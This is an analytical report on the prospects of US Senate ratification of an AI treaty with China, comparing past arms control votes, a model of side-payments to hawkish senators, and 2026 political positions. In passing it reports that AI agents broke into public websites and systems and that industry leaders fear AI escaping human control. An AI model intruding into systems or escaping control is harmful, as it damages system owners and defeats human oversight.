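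A president might try to go further by following Obama's example and using powers that Congress has already granted, most obviously export controls. These let the government restrict sales of AI chips and transfers of advanced models to other countries, and they can also cover sharing controlled technology with foreign citizens inside the United States. But a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there has not clearly exported anything. An administration that used export controls to cap that company's training runs would probably face a lawsuit, and if it lost, the United States could no longer keep its side of the agreement.

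The next president can also easily stop using existing powers. In October 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used a 1950 law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. China would have good reason to doubt an American president's promise if it rested on an order like this.

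MIRI's draft would need new legislation, because it is hard to find authority in existing law for its ceiling on training or for Chinese inspectors in American data centres. A president might start with a political commitment to exchange information and ask Congress for binding limits later. This would fit MIRI's idea of building up in stages.

### Whether treaties last longer

Republicans argued in 2015 that a treaty would have outlasted Obama. Marco Rubio made the same point in 2022, saying that non-treaty agreements "are very likely to vanish with the election of a new president". But presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate:

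- **The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.** The Senate approved it in 1972. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, because he wanted to build missile defences that it prohibited.
- **The treaty on intermediate-range missiles.** The Senate approved it in 1988 by 93 votes to 5. Trump left in August 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of deploying a missile that broke it.
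- **The Open Skies Treaty.** It let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Trump left in November 2020. Congress had passed a law the year before requiring notice to Congress and consultation with allies first, and Roll Call's *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most* reports that he did not meet its requirements.

The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* points out that the Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. When Carter decided in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court left the president and Congress to settle the dispute. Roll Call notes that in 2022 Republicans wanted any renewed Iran deal to be a treaty, while threatening that a future president could leave it without a Senate vote.

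Treaties have still lasted longer. The United States stayed in the missile defence treaty for 30 years, the intermediate-range treaty for 31 and Open Skies for almost 19, compared with less than three years for the Iran deal. The treaty form probably explains some of this difference, since leaving a treaty usually requires notice and does more damage to a country's reputation. But the two-thirds rule also selects for agreements that both parties support, which would probably last longer in any form. The American moratorium on nuclear tests has lasted more than 30 years without a ratified treaty. The Iran deal had no Republican support in the Senate, and the next Republican president withdrew from it.

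Congress can try to make an agreement harder to leave. In 2022 Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored a measure to stop a president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it 21 to 1, and Congress passed a version in December 2023. Senators could add a similar clause to an AI agreement, though after the withdrawal from Open Skies they could not be sure a president would obey it.

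Domestic law may offer better protection. If Congress capped training runs in a statute that did not depend on the agreement, the cap would still bind companies after a president withdrew. The president would have to persuade both houses to repeal the law, or else decline to enforce it, as critics say Trump did with the Iran review act in 2026.

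## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six agreements with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan brought to a vote in 1988. The percentages include only senators who voted, and the Democratic figures include independents who sat with the party. The Iran deal did not need the Senate's consent, so its row gives the share of each party that voted to protect it by opposing an end to debate on a resolution of disapproval.

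| Agreement | President's party | Months from signature to vote | Result | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Endorser | Side-payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Democratic | 2 | Approved, 80–19 | 83% | 76% | Jackson, Dirksen | Underground tests, funds for laboratories |
| SALT II, 1979 | Democratic | No vote | Shelved after 6 months | – | – | Nunn, who never committed himself | About 4% growth in military spending |
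| INF Treaty, 1988 | Republican | 6 | Approved, 93–5 | 98% | 91% | None needed | No military spending |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Republican at signature, Democratic at vote | 51 | Approved, 74–26 | 100% | 53% | Chemical industry, Lott | Reorganisation of foreign policy agencies |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Democratic | 37 | Rejected, 48–51 | 100% | 7% | None | Nothing new |
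| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 8 | Approved, 71–26 | 100% | 33% | Corker, Alexander | $85 billion plan for nuclear weapons work |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Democratic | 2 | Survived, 58–42 with 60 needed | 91% | 0% | No Republican | None |

Kreps and colleagues have a similar table of treaties since 1945, but a few of its entries are wrong. It dates the signing of New START to 2009 and puts Democratic support at 90 percent. Obama signed the treaty in 2010, and ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that every Democrat who voted supported it. The table also has the Senate approving the first START treaty in 1994, under Clinton, but Congressional Digest's *Arms Limitation Treaties Timeline* puts the vote in October 1992, under George H. W. Bush. For the Moscow Treaty, the table gives 94 to 0 in 2002, while the paper's own text has the correct vote, 95 to 0 in March 2003. These errors don't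 damage the paper's argument, and correcting the START date slightly helps it by adding another easy approval under a Republican president.

Every treaty that passed won votes from at least a third of the senators in each party. Support from military leaders was not enough, because they also backed SALT II and the 1999 test ban, neither of which the Senate approved. Delay did not decide the outcome either. The two slowest treaties each spent at least two years in a committee that Jesse Helms chaired, and one of them passed.

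The cases differ most in the concessions presidents made. In 1963, 1979 and 2010, Democratic presidents offered to fund weapons work that the treaties did not restrict. In 1997, the main concession was unrelated to weapons and went to a senator who still voted no. Reagan made no concessions to hawks in 1988.

### The INF Treaty: an easy vote for a hawk

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It required their countries to destroy about 2,611 ground-launched missiles with ranges between 300 and 3,400 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Alan Cranston, a Democrat who supported the treaty, acknowledged that this would eliminate only 4 percent of the superpowers' nuclear warheads.

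The inspections were more ambitious. At first, American inspectors could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. An American team would also live beside a Soviet missile factory near the Urals, and a Soviet team would live beside an American one in Utah.

Senators spent five months on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and found flaws that the administration had missed. Secretary of State George Shultz had to go back to Geneva to settle them with his Soviet counterpart. But senators already knew the treaty well, because a bipartisan Arms Control Observer Group had followed the negotiations. Annenberg Classroom's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Adopted* credits the group with the treaty's easy approval.

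Helms led the opposition to the INF Treaty. He began by arguing that Gorbachev had no authority to sign it because he led the Communist Party and not the government. No amendment to the treaty's text won more than 26 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Only Helms, three other Republicans and one Democrat voted against the treaty itself. Even optimistic supporters had expected about ten votes against it.

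Reagan did have to accept one provision he disliked. He wanted the treaty approved before he met Gorbachev in Moscow the following week. The Democrats, who controlled the Senate, pushed the vote through in time, but they added a provision that a president may not change the Senate's interpretation of a treaty without its approval. They had in mind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the administration had tried to reinterpret so that it could test missile defences. Twenty Republicans also backed the provision, and Reagan said he had doubts about its constitutionality. He already had the votes to approve the treaty, so he accepted the provision in return for a quick vote, and it did not affect the military budget.

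### Why a dove has to pay more

Kreps and colleagues built their model to explain why some presidents pay so much more than others. In it, a politician's satisfaction with the country's military policy is:

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + f)

Here m is the share of its resources that the United States devotes to its military, and f is the same share for the rival. The first part, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The second part is the international influence that military strength brings, which depends on how large the American effort is compared with the two countries' total. The number g measures how much the politician values that influence, and is high for hawks and low for doves.

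The president and an expert in the Senate both know whether the rival can be trusted to keep the treaty. The pivotal senator does not, and has to judge from what they do.

These numbers are our own illustration, not the paper's. Suppose each country devotes 0.3 of its resources to its military and a treaty would cut both to 0.2. If the rival complies, the military balance stays the same and everyone gains the 0.1 that the country saves. If the rival cheats and stays at 0.3, the country still saves 0.1, but its share of the two countries' total military effort falls from one half to two fifths, so a politician loses 0.1 × g in influence.

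| | g | Change if the rival complies | Change if the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dovish president | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Pivotal senator | 1.5 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Expert from the other party, who also loses 0.12 by giving the president a victory | 1.5 | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The dovish president gains from a treaty even if the rival cheats, and so would sign it whether or not it is safe. The pivotal senator therefore learns nothing from the signature. This senator gains 0.10 if the rival complies and loses 0.05 if it cheats, and so should vote yes only if the probability of compliance is above one third.

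A president with a g of 1.5 would lose by signing an unsafe treaty, so if that president signs a treaty, the senator can conclude without further reassurance that it is safe. In this example, the same is true of any president with a g above 1. But a president can be so hawkish that even the smallest cut the rival would accept is too much, and then there is no treaty to vote on.

The dove can get the same reassurance from the expert by offering a side-payment. If the treaty is safe, the expert needs a side-payment worth 0.02 to make up for handing the other party a victory, but needs 0.17 if it is unsafe. No dove would offer 0.17 for a treaty that brings a gain of only 0.02. So when colleagues see the expert accept a small side-payment, they can infer that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president gave it in exchange for the endorsement.

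The president could offer the payment to the pivotal senator instead. But a president with an unsafe treaty could make the same offer, so to convince the senator, it would have to be bigger than such a president could match. The expert already knows whether the treaty is safe, so a president with a safe treaty only has to offer enough for the expert to accept.

A dovish president who does not want to give the expert something in return for an endorsement can negotiate smaller cuts, which the expert will endorse anyway, or pursue deep cuts without the endorsement and risk losing the vote. In the paper's appendix, Kreps and colleagues show that going without the endorsement can be the better choice when the expert is very hawkish or very partisan. They also show that when the president does give something for the endorsement, the cuts match what someone halfway between the president and the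 expert in hawkishness would have chosen.

The proofs assume that g is more than four times the rival's military effort, but the dove in our illustration has a g of 0.8, which is less than four times the rival's effort (1.2). Under that assumption, a president can want to cut regardless of what the rival does only if the United States starts with the larger military effort. The reasoning about what the expert demands is the same either way.

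### How well the model fits each case

New START looks like the best match. Obama had a reputation as a dove, offered spending on weapons work in exchange for support, and had a suitably hawkish endorser in Bob Corker. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that George W. Bush could simply have asked senators to trust him, but that they doubted Obama had made the best deal he could.

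But senators in 2010 already had enough information about the treaty. Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START* says that in April few people expected a fight, because military leaders and Republican former officials supported the treaty. These supporters were experts, many of them were hawks, and they asked Obama for nothing. If the pivotal senator had needed only reassurance that the treaty was safe, their word should have been enough. More likely, the $85 billion made up for the political harm of helping Obama, or some senators simply wanted the money.

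The 1963 treaty fits in most respects, with Kennedy's safeguards as the concession and Henry Jackson as the expert. Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, played a different part. Time's *The Congress* reported that he told his colleagues he did not want his tombstone to read, "He knew what happened at Hiroshima, but he did not take a first step." He did not claim to know more about nuclear weapons than they did, and his speech contained no evidence about whether the Soviet Union would comply. But because he led the party, the speech made a yes vote safer for other Republicans, which in the model's terms reduced their partisan loss.

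SALT II is a harder case than Kreps and colleagues allow. They place politicians on a left-right scale using DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on all of a legislator's recorded votes. Sam Nunn, a member of Carter's party, was slightly to the left of the pivotal senator on this scale. Their model implies that such a senator would endorse a safe treaty without asking for anything in return, but Nunn asked for billions of dollars.

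One explanation is that the scores understate how hawkish Nunn was on defence, since they cover every subject the Senate votes on. Another is that he asked because Carter needed him, which gave him room to bargain. In the model, the president makes a single offer, just large enough for the expert to accept, but a real senator can hold out for more. In the illustration, an expert who bargained hard could raise the offer from 0.02 to 0.10, the most that a dove with a safe treaty would give.

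The model better explains the end of the SALT II debate. As senators lost confidence in Soviet intentions, no concession that Carter could realistically offer would have persuaded them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is not in the paper's table, and the model leaves out two of its features. First, every signed treaty in the model reaches a vote, so no one is in Helms's position of being able to demand concessions for allowing one. Second, the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons. Suppose, in the illustration, that the country was going to cut from 0.3 to 0.2 with or without a treaty. If the rival then complies, the senator with a g of 1.5 gains 0.15 in influence. If the rival cheats, the senator loses nothing from the treaty. Such a treaty is worth approving even if the chance of compliance is small, as Madeleine Albright argued in 1997. This also explains why senators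 did not insist on a large military programme in return.

The model explains why Clinton was likely to lose a vote on the 1999 test ban, but not why the vote took place. He was a dovish president who had no endorser and offered no new side-payment. Richard Lugar's refusal to support the treaty probably did the kind of damage the model describes, since senators knew that he usually supported arms control. But the president in the model knows what senators want and gambles deliberately, whereas Clinton's allies accepted a vote because they had miscounted. Most Republicans had also made up their minds before the hearings, so they were not waiting for an expert's signal. And because the White House never found out what doubtful Republicans wanted, nobody can say whether they would have demanded too much.

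### How much a hawkish reputation helps

Republican presidents signed nine of the 15 agreements in the paper's table. The Senate approved all nine, with no more than six votes against any of them. Democratic presidents signed the other six, and the Senate approved four. Of those four, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 passed 88 to 0, and the other three each drew at least 15 votes against.

This difference could be partly luck. If the two failures had fallen at random among the 15 agreements, both would have been Democratic ones about one time in seven. Kreps and colleagues say that the two parties' ratification rates do not differ significantly.

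The treaties also differed. Doves tend to want deeper cuts than hawks do. The 1999 test ban was permanent, while Bush's Moscow Treaty required little that he had not already planned. Some of the hawks' advantage may come from signing treaties that are easier to approve.

Clinton's presidency helps to separate these explanations, because a Republican-majority Senate voted on three arms control treaties during those years. In 1996, 91 percent of Republican senators supported START II, which George H. W. Bush had signed. In 1997, 53 percent supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Bush had also signed. In 1999, only 7 percent supported the test ban, which Clinton had signed. A Republican signature may well have helped, but it cannot explain the gap between the first two treaties, because Bush signed both and the Senate voted on both under Clinton. Republicans had specific objections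 to the chemical treaty, such as the difficulty of verifying it and the burden on business.

Goldfien (2025) argues in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that hawks have this advantage only where leaders face elections. To end a rivalry, a leader must want an agreement and be able to carry it out at home. Doves are more willing to agree, but hawks can more easily persuade the public that an agreement is wise. Autocrats need public support less than elected leaders do, so a dove's willingness matters more in an autocracy. The most promising pair is therefore an elected hawk and an autocratic dove, which for an AI agreement with China would mean a hawkish American president and a dovish Chinese leader.

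Goldfien tests this on two pairs of leaders, Reagan with Gorbachev and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt. Gorbachev removed his long-serving hardline foreign minister and promoted officials who favoured cooperation, and he showed little sign of worrying about public opinion. He also saw the value of dealing with a hawk. In July 1986 Richard Nixon advised him to negotiate with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president. After Reagan's death, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

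Both cases paired an elected hawk with an autocratic dove, and both ended in agreement. They show how such a pair can succeed, but not that other pairs do worse. The argument also depends on voters, who pay little attention to treaties. Kreps and colleagues note that a Pew survey in December 2010 found that most Americans supported New START, but that 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. In a treaty vote, a president mostly has to convince senators.

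A hawk's credibility also helps only once the hawk wants an agreement. At his first press conference, in 1981, Reagan dismissed détente, the earlier policy of easing tensions with Moscow, as a "one-way street". He signed the INF Treaty almost seven years later.

### How the parties moved apart

Party made little difference in 1963. Fascinating Politics' *The Ratification of the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts eight Republicans against the treaty, so the other 11 opponents came from Kennedy's own party. Democrats then had a large conservative wing, mostly from the South, and Republicans had a liberal one. The gap between the two parties' support was 7 percentage points in both 1963 and 1988, 47 in 1997, 93 in 1999, 67 in 2010 and 91 in the vote on the Iran deal.

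Republican support for limiting nuclear tests fell between 1992 and 1999. In 1992 the Senate voted 68 to 26 to suspend American tests for nine months and to end them after 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*, 17 Republicans voted for this and 23 against, so 43 percent supported it, although their own party's president had threatened a veto. In 1999 only four Republicans, or 7 percent, voted for the test ban treaty. The fall is large even allowing for the fact that a treaty is much harder to undo than a law and that some of the 17 had left the Senate by then.

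The fight over New START's preamble is another sign. One amendment would have removed a passage linking offensive weapons to missile defence, forcing Obama to reopen negotiations with Russia. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 282* records that Republicans voted 36 to 3 for it and Democrats 55 to 0 against. In 1988, the most popular amendment to the INF Treaty's text won only 26 votes, though the Senate had 46 Republicans.

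The division soon affected appointments too. In 2014 Marco Rubio opposed Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the New START negotiations, for a senior arms control post. He wanted the administration to rule out cutting American weapons without a treaty, and was not satisfied when Gottemoeller said such cuts were "not on the table". The Carnegie Endowment (2014) pointed out that such cuts had been very rare and suggested that party politics was spreading into a once largely nonpartisan field.

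In the model, polarization increases the side-payment an expert requires to endorse a treaty. The expert in the illustration lost 0.12 by giving the other party a victory and asked for 0.02. If that loss is below 0.10, the expert will endorse a safe treaty without a side-payment. If it grows to 0.20, the expert will ask for 0.10, which is everything the dovish president stands to gain from a safe treaty. With any larger loss, no deal is worth making. A moderate increase in partisanship can therefore take a president from needing no side-payment to needing one larger than the gain from the treaty.

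In a 2018 paper, Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents in this position to sign weaker treaties or look for ways around the two-thirds rule. Obama had already done the latter with Iran in 2015.

It is unclear whether polarization would hurt a Republican president as much. Democrats voted unanimously for the Moscow Treaty in 2003, though many thought it weak, and no major arms control treaty signed by a Republican has come to a vote since. If Democrats were now as reluctant to give a Republican president a victory as Republicans were to give Obama one, a hawkish president would also have to make concessions, perhaps by accepting the kind of legal limits on presidential power that Democrats obtained in 1988.

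### Missing votes and a passive rival

The Senate's votes are a biased sample of arms control treaties because presidents rarely submit treaties they expect the Senate to reject, and Senate leaders rarely schedule votes on them. The 1999 vote on the test ban treaty is an exception, largely because the treaty's supporters misjudged their chances. As a result, most of what we know about the concessions presidents made to win votes comes from treaties that were close enough to passing to justify them.

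We also cannot tell from a senator's behaviour how much of what the senator demands for a vote is due to hawkishness and how much to party. In the model, any partisan senator would act exactly like some more hawkish senator with no partisan motive. The distinction matters to a president trying to win votes, because more weapons funding might satisfy a hawk, but a partisan might prefer to wait until after an election or to share the credit.

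The model also treats the rival as passive. In practice, a president could point to a hawkish Senate and ask the rival for better terms, and those terms might win the expert's support without a side-payment. Presidents sometimes bring important senators or their allies into the negotiations for this reason, as Carter did with Jackson's protégé, Edward Rowny. But those senators can still ask for more after the president signs the treaty.

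The rival might object to the side-payments. If a president wins senators' votes by promising new weapons, the rival may decide that its own cuts are no longer safe and withdraw. Kreps and colleagues found no sign that Moscow objected to the increases that Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because both governments expected arms control to push military effort into areas the treaties did not cover. If a rival insisted on limiting those areas too, a dovish president would have much less to offer the Senate.

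## Which senators would have to support an AI treaty

Democrats will control the Senate that convenes in January 2027. Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 53 seats and the Democratic caucus held 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). Democrats will now have a 56-44 majority (Thomas, 2026, *Mary Peltola projected to flip Alaska Senate seat, giving Democrats 56-44 majority*). The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party but are not members of it.

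If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports an AI treaty, it needs the votes of 11 Republicans, a quarter of the Republicans in the Senate. Kennedy also needed 11 Republicans for the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. For each Democrat who votes no, the treaty needs one more Republican.

The table applies the Republican support for earlier agreements to the new Senate. It is only arithmetic, not a forecast.

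| If Republicans supported an AI treaty as they did | Share in favour | Republican votes out of 44 | Democrats needed out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The INF Treaty, 1988 | 91% | 40 | 27 |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 23 | 44 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 15 | 52 |
| The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 7% | 3 | 64, so it fails |
| The Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | 0% | 0 | 67, so it fails |

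If 13 Republicans voted for an AI treaty, as 13 did for New START, it would pass even if four Democrats voted no. But of those 13 New START supporters, only Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Susan Collins of Maine were still in the Senate in 2026, and the Democrats won Collins's seat in November.

Some of the 56 Democrats might not support an AI treaty either. Several will represent states that usually elect Republicans. The party had not won a Senate race in Texas since 1988 or in Kansas since 1932, and Donald Trump won Alaska by 13.1 points in 2024 (Hanson 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). Senators from these states may be wary of a pact with China that Republicans could use against them, though this is a guess.

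### The Democrats who have asked for an agreement

The clearest Senate support for an AI agreement is a letter that 17 Democrats sent Trump on 23 September 2026, just before he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led it, and the other signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Ben Ray Luján. They asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms".

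The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union, which produced agreements that each side could check. They did not want talks with China to delay stronger safeguards at home.

The seventeen senators who signed the letter make up about a quarter of the 67 votes a treaty needs, and signing a letter commits a senator to much less than voting for a treaty. They asked Trump to "consider" a pause, whereas MIRI's draft would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. Some of them might accept testing standards but reject a ban.

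The 30 members of the new caucus who did not sign were not necessarily opposed. At least ten of them could not have signed because they were not yet in the Senate. These are the winners of the nine seats the Democrats gained and Abdul El-Sayed, who won an open seat in Michigan.

Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has gone further and called for an AI treaty with China, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reported on 14 September. He pointed to the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in the 1980s. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that on 23 September he introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

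A permanent ban would probably be harder to pass than one with an end date or a way to lift it, because permanence was one of the main objections to the 1999 test ban. MIRI's draft is easier to defend on this point because it would allow superintelligence once someone showed how to build it safely.

### Support for rules at home is not support for a pact with China

Some Republicans want the government to regulate AI. The best known is Josh Hawley of Missouri, who sponsored a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The senators cited recent cases in which AI agents had broken into public websites and systems, and argued that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

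Their push came about a week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human existence. In the House, members of both parties were promoting two bills, one to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems and one to regulate the most advanced models.

None of these bills requires Chinese agreement, so a senator can support them while opposing any deal with Beijing. Hawley, for example, introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off AI research, investment and trade between the US and China. He may think both that AI is dangerous and that China cannot be trusted, and winning his vote for a treaty would mean overcoming the second belief.

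Other Republicans care most about staying ahead of China. Ted Cruz of Texas introduced a bill in 2025 that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules, and argued that lighter regulation would help the United States beat China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

Many Democrats also see China as a rival. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, pressed Trump in September to restrict China's access to American AI chips and chipmaking equipment. A president could still negotiate a treaty, either keeping these controls during the talks or offering to relax them in return for Chinese concessions. But Schumer opposed Obama's nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, so even a Democratic president could not assume he would vote for an AI treaty.

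The domestic bills are easier to get through the Senate than a treaty. With 56 Democrats, a bill needs only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. A congressional-executive agreement with China needs the same 60 votes, plus a majority in the House. If Trump vetoed either one, its supporters would need 67 senators and two thirds of the House.

Domestic rules might still help a treaty later. If Congress limited American AI companies first, those companies would have a reason to want their Chinese competitors bound too, as the chemical companies wanted their foreign rivals bound in 1997. This is an inference from one case, though, and AI companies might find it easier to lobby Congress to repeal the limits than to wait for China to accept them.

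### What Trump has said

Trump has rejected the warnings about AI and international rules for it. On 14 September 2026 he wrote on his social network that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". In the same post, which Solender links to, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing" to stand in the way of AI.

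Eight days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac's *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (2026) reports that he likened people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. He also said that whoever masters the technology first wins. He said his government would watch AI closely through the Justice Department, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

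Before the speech, leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China had signed the call, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

Trump rejected a worldwide scheme at the UN, but that leaves room for a deal between two countries. He also said of AI that "we have to be careful", and later that week he made a first, small agreement with Xi.

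### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November. They would also set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was not clear which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

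China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches this except on the name of the technology. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition.

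The most specific claim came the next day from Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version is much narrower, since it would let AI choose targets within an operation that a person had approved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

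A president can agree to talks, an incident channel and a general promise about military decisions without the Senate, but none of these limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, while Trump was negotiating, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American AI companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

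The talks could still prepare the way for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union talked for years before agreeing on inspections, and an incident channel would at least require officials to discuss what counts as a dangerous event. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### The AI companies

In 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for more regulation and for "pacing" the technology. Xinhua reported that several American AI industry leaders wanted a coordinated slowdown because they feared AI could begin to improve itself or escape human control.

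AI companies' support for limits on their own business seems more surprising than the chemical industry's support for the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention, because the AI companies have far more to lose. There is some reason to believe a company that asks for such limits, since they would restrict its own business.

But the companies that are already ahead may favor a freeze because it would stop smaller rivals from catching up. Donald Rumsfeld made much the same argument about large chemical companies in 1997. Trump's question about industry leaders who ask for regulation shows that a Republican president can also suspect their motives. Senators could test the companies' sincerity by asking whether they support a specific text, including its inspections, since a general call for pacing commits them to very little.

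The industry is also divided, and both sides have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards.

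This money was mainly about American regulation, not a treaty with China, but a Republican who voted for a treaty might face a well-funded opponent in the next primary. Chipmakers such as Nvidia would also have reason to oppose a treaty, since a ceiling on training would probably reduce demand for their most expensive products.

### The armed forces

Every arms control treaty the Senate approved in the cases above had the support of the Joint Chiefs or their chairman. The chiefs have no AI treaty to judge yet, but the Pentagon's stated policy is to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend.

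The Pentagon has also resisted limits on how it uses AI. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Republicans who sided with Hegseth would probably not take Anthropic's word that a treaty was safe.

A ceiling on training would cut off the supply of better models that Hegseth wants. Military leaders might accept this if they believed China was stopping too, and some might welcome it if they thought the United States was ahead. They might also fear AI that attacks American networks or that commanders cannot control. No one can tell from public statements how the Chiefs would balance these interests. Their predecessors changed their position on the test ban within a few months in 1963.

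### What voters think

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly.

The poll did not ask about a treaty. People who think AI is developing too fast might want stricter American rules, a pact with China, or neither if they expect China to cheat. Support for a treaty could fall once a president published one that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

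The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999 despite public support, and in Pew's December 2010 survey 83 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about New START. Many more people have used AI than have thought about nuclear testing, so an AI treaty might get more attention. The effect of that attention on votes would depend on whether Republican primary voters care about the treaty, because they could vote out a Republican senator for supporting or blocking it.

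### A route under a Republican president

Trump's term runs until January 2029, so only a Republican president is likely to submit a treaty to the Senate elected in 2026. If Trump or a Republican successor signed a treaty and pressed senators to approve it, it could probably get enough votes. Even if half the Republicans voted against it, the support of 45 of the 56 Democrats would be enough.

Democrats would have their own doubts. Some might object to giving Trump a success before the 2028 election, or demand protection against a sudden withdrawal because he has left two arms control treaties. Others might think the terms too weak. But Democrats supported Bush's Moscow Treaty despite similar complaints, and the 17 signers of the September letter have already asked Trump for an agreement.

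This route lacks a president who wants a treaty. Trump would have to change his position on regulation, which is possible but would probably take a serious incident or strong evidence that China was about to overtake the United States. Solender observes that cross-party lawmaking now tends to follow crises, as after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

Trump could also sign a treaty late in his term and leave the vote to his successor, as George H. W. Bush did with START II and the Chemical Weapons Convention. If most Democrats voted yes, the Republican support that either treaty received under Clinton would be enough to approve an AI treaty in a Senate like the new one. A Democratic president who inherited a signed treaty would have a much better chance of winning approval than one who had to negotiate it.

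### A route under a Democratic president

Barring something extraordinary, a Democrat could not become president until January 2029, after voters have elected another third of the Senate. If Democrats still held 56 seats to the Republicans' 44, the president would need the votes of all the Democrats and 11 Republicans.

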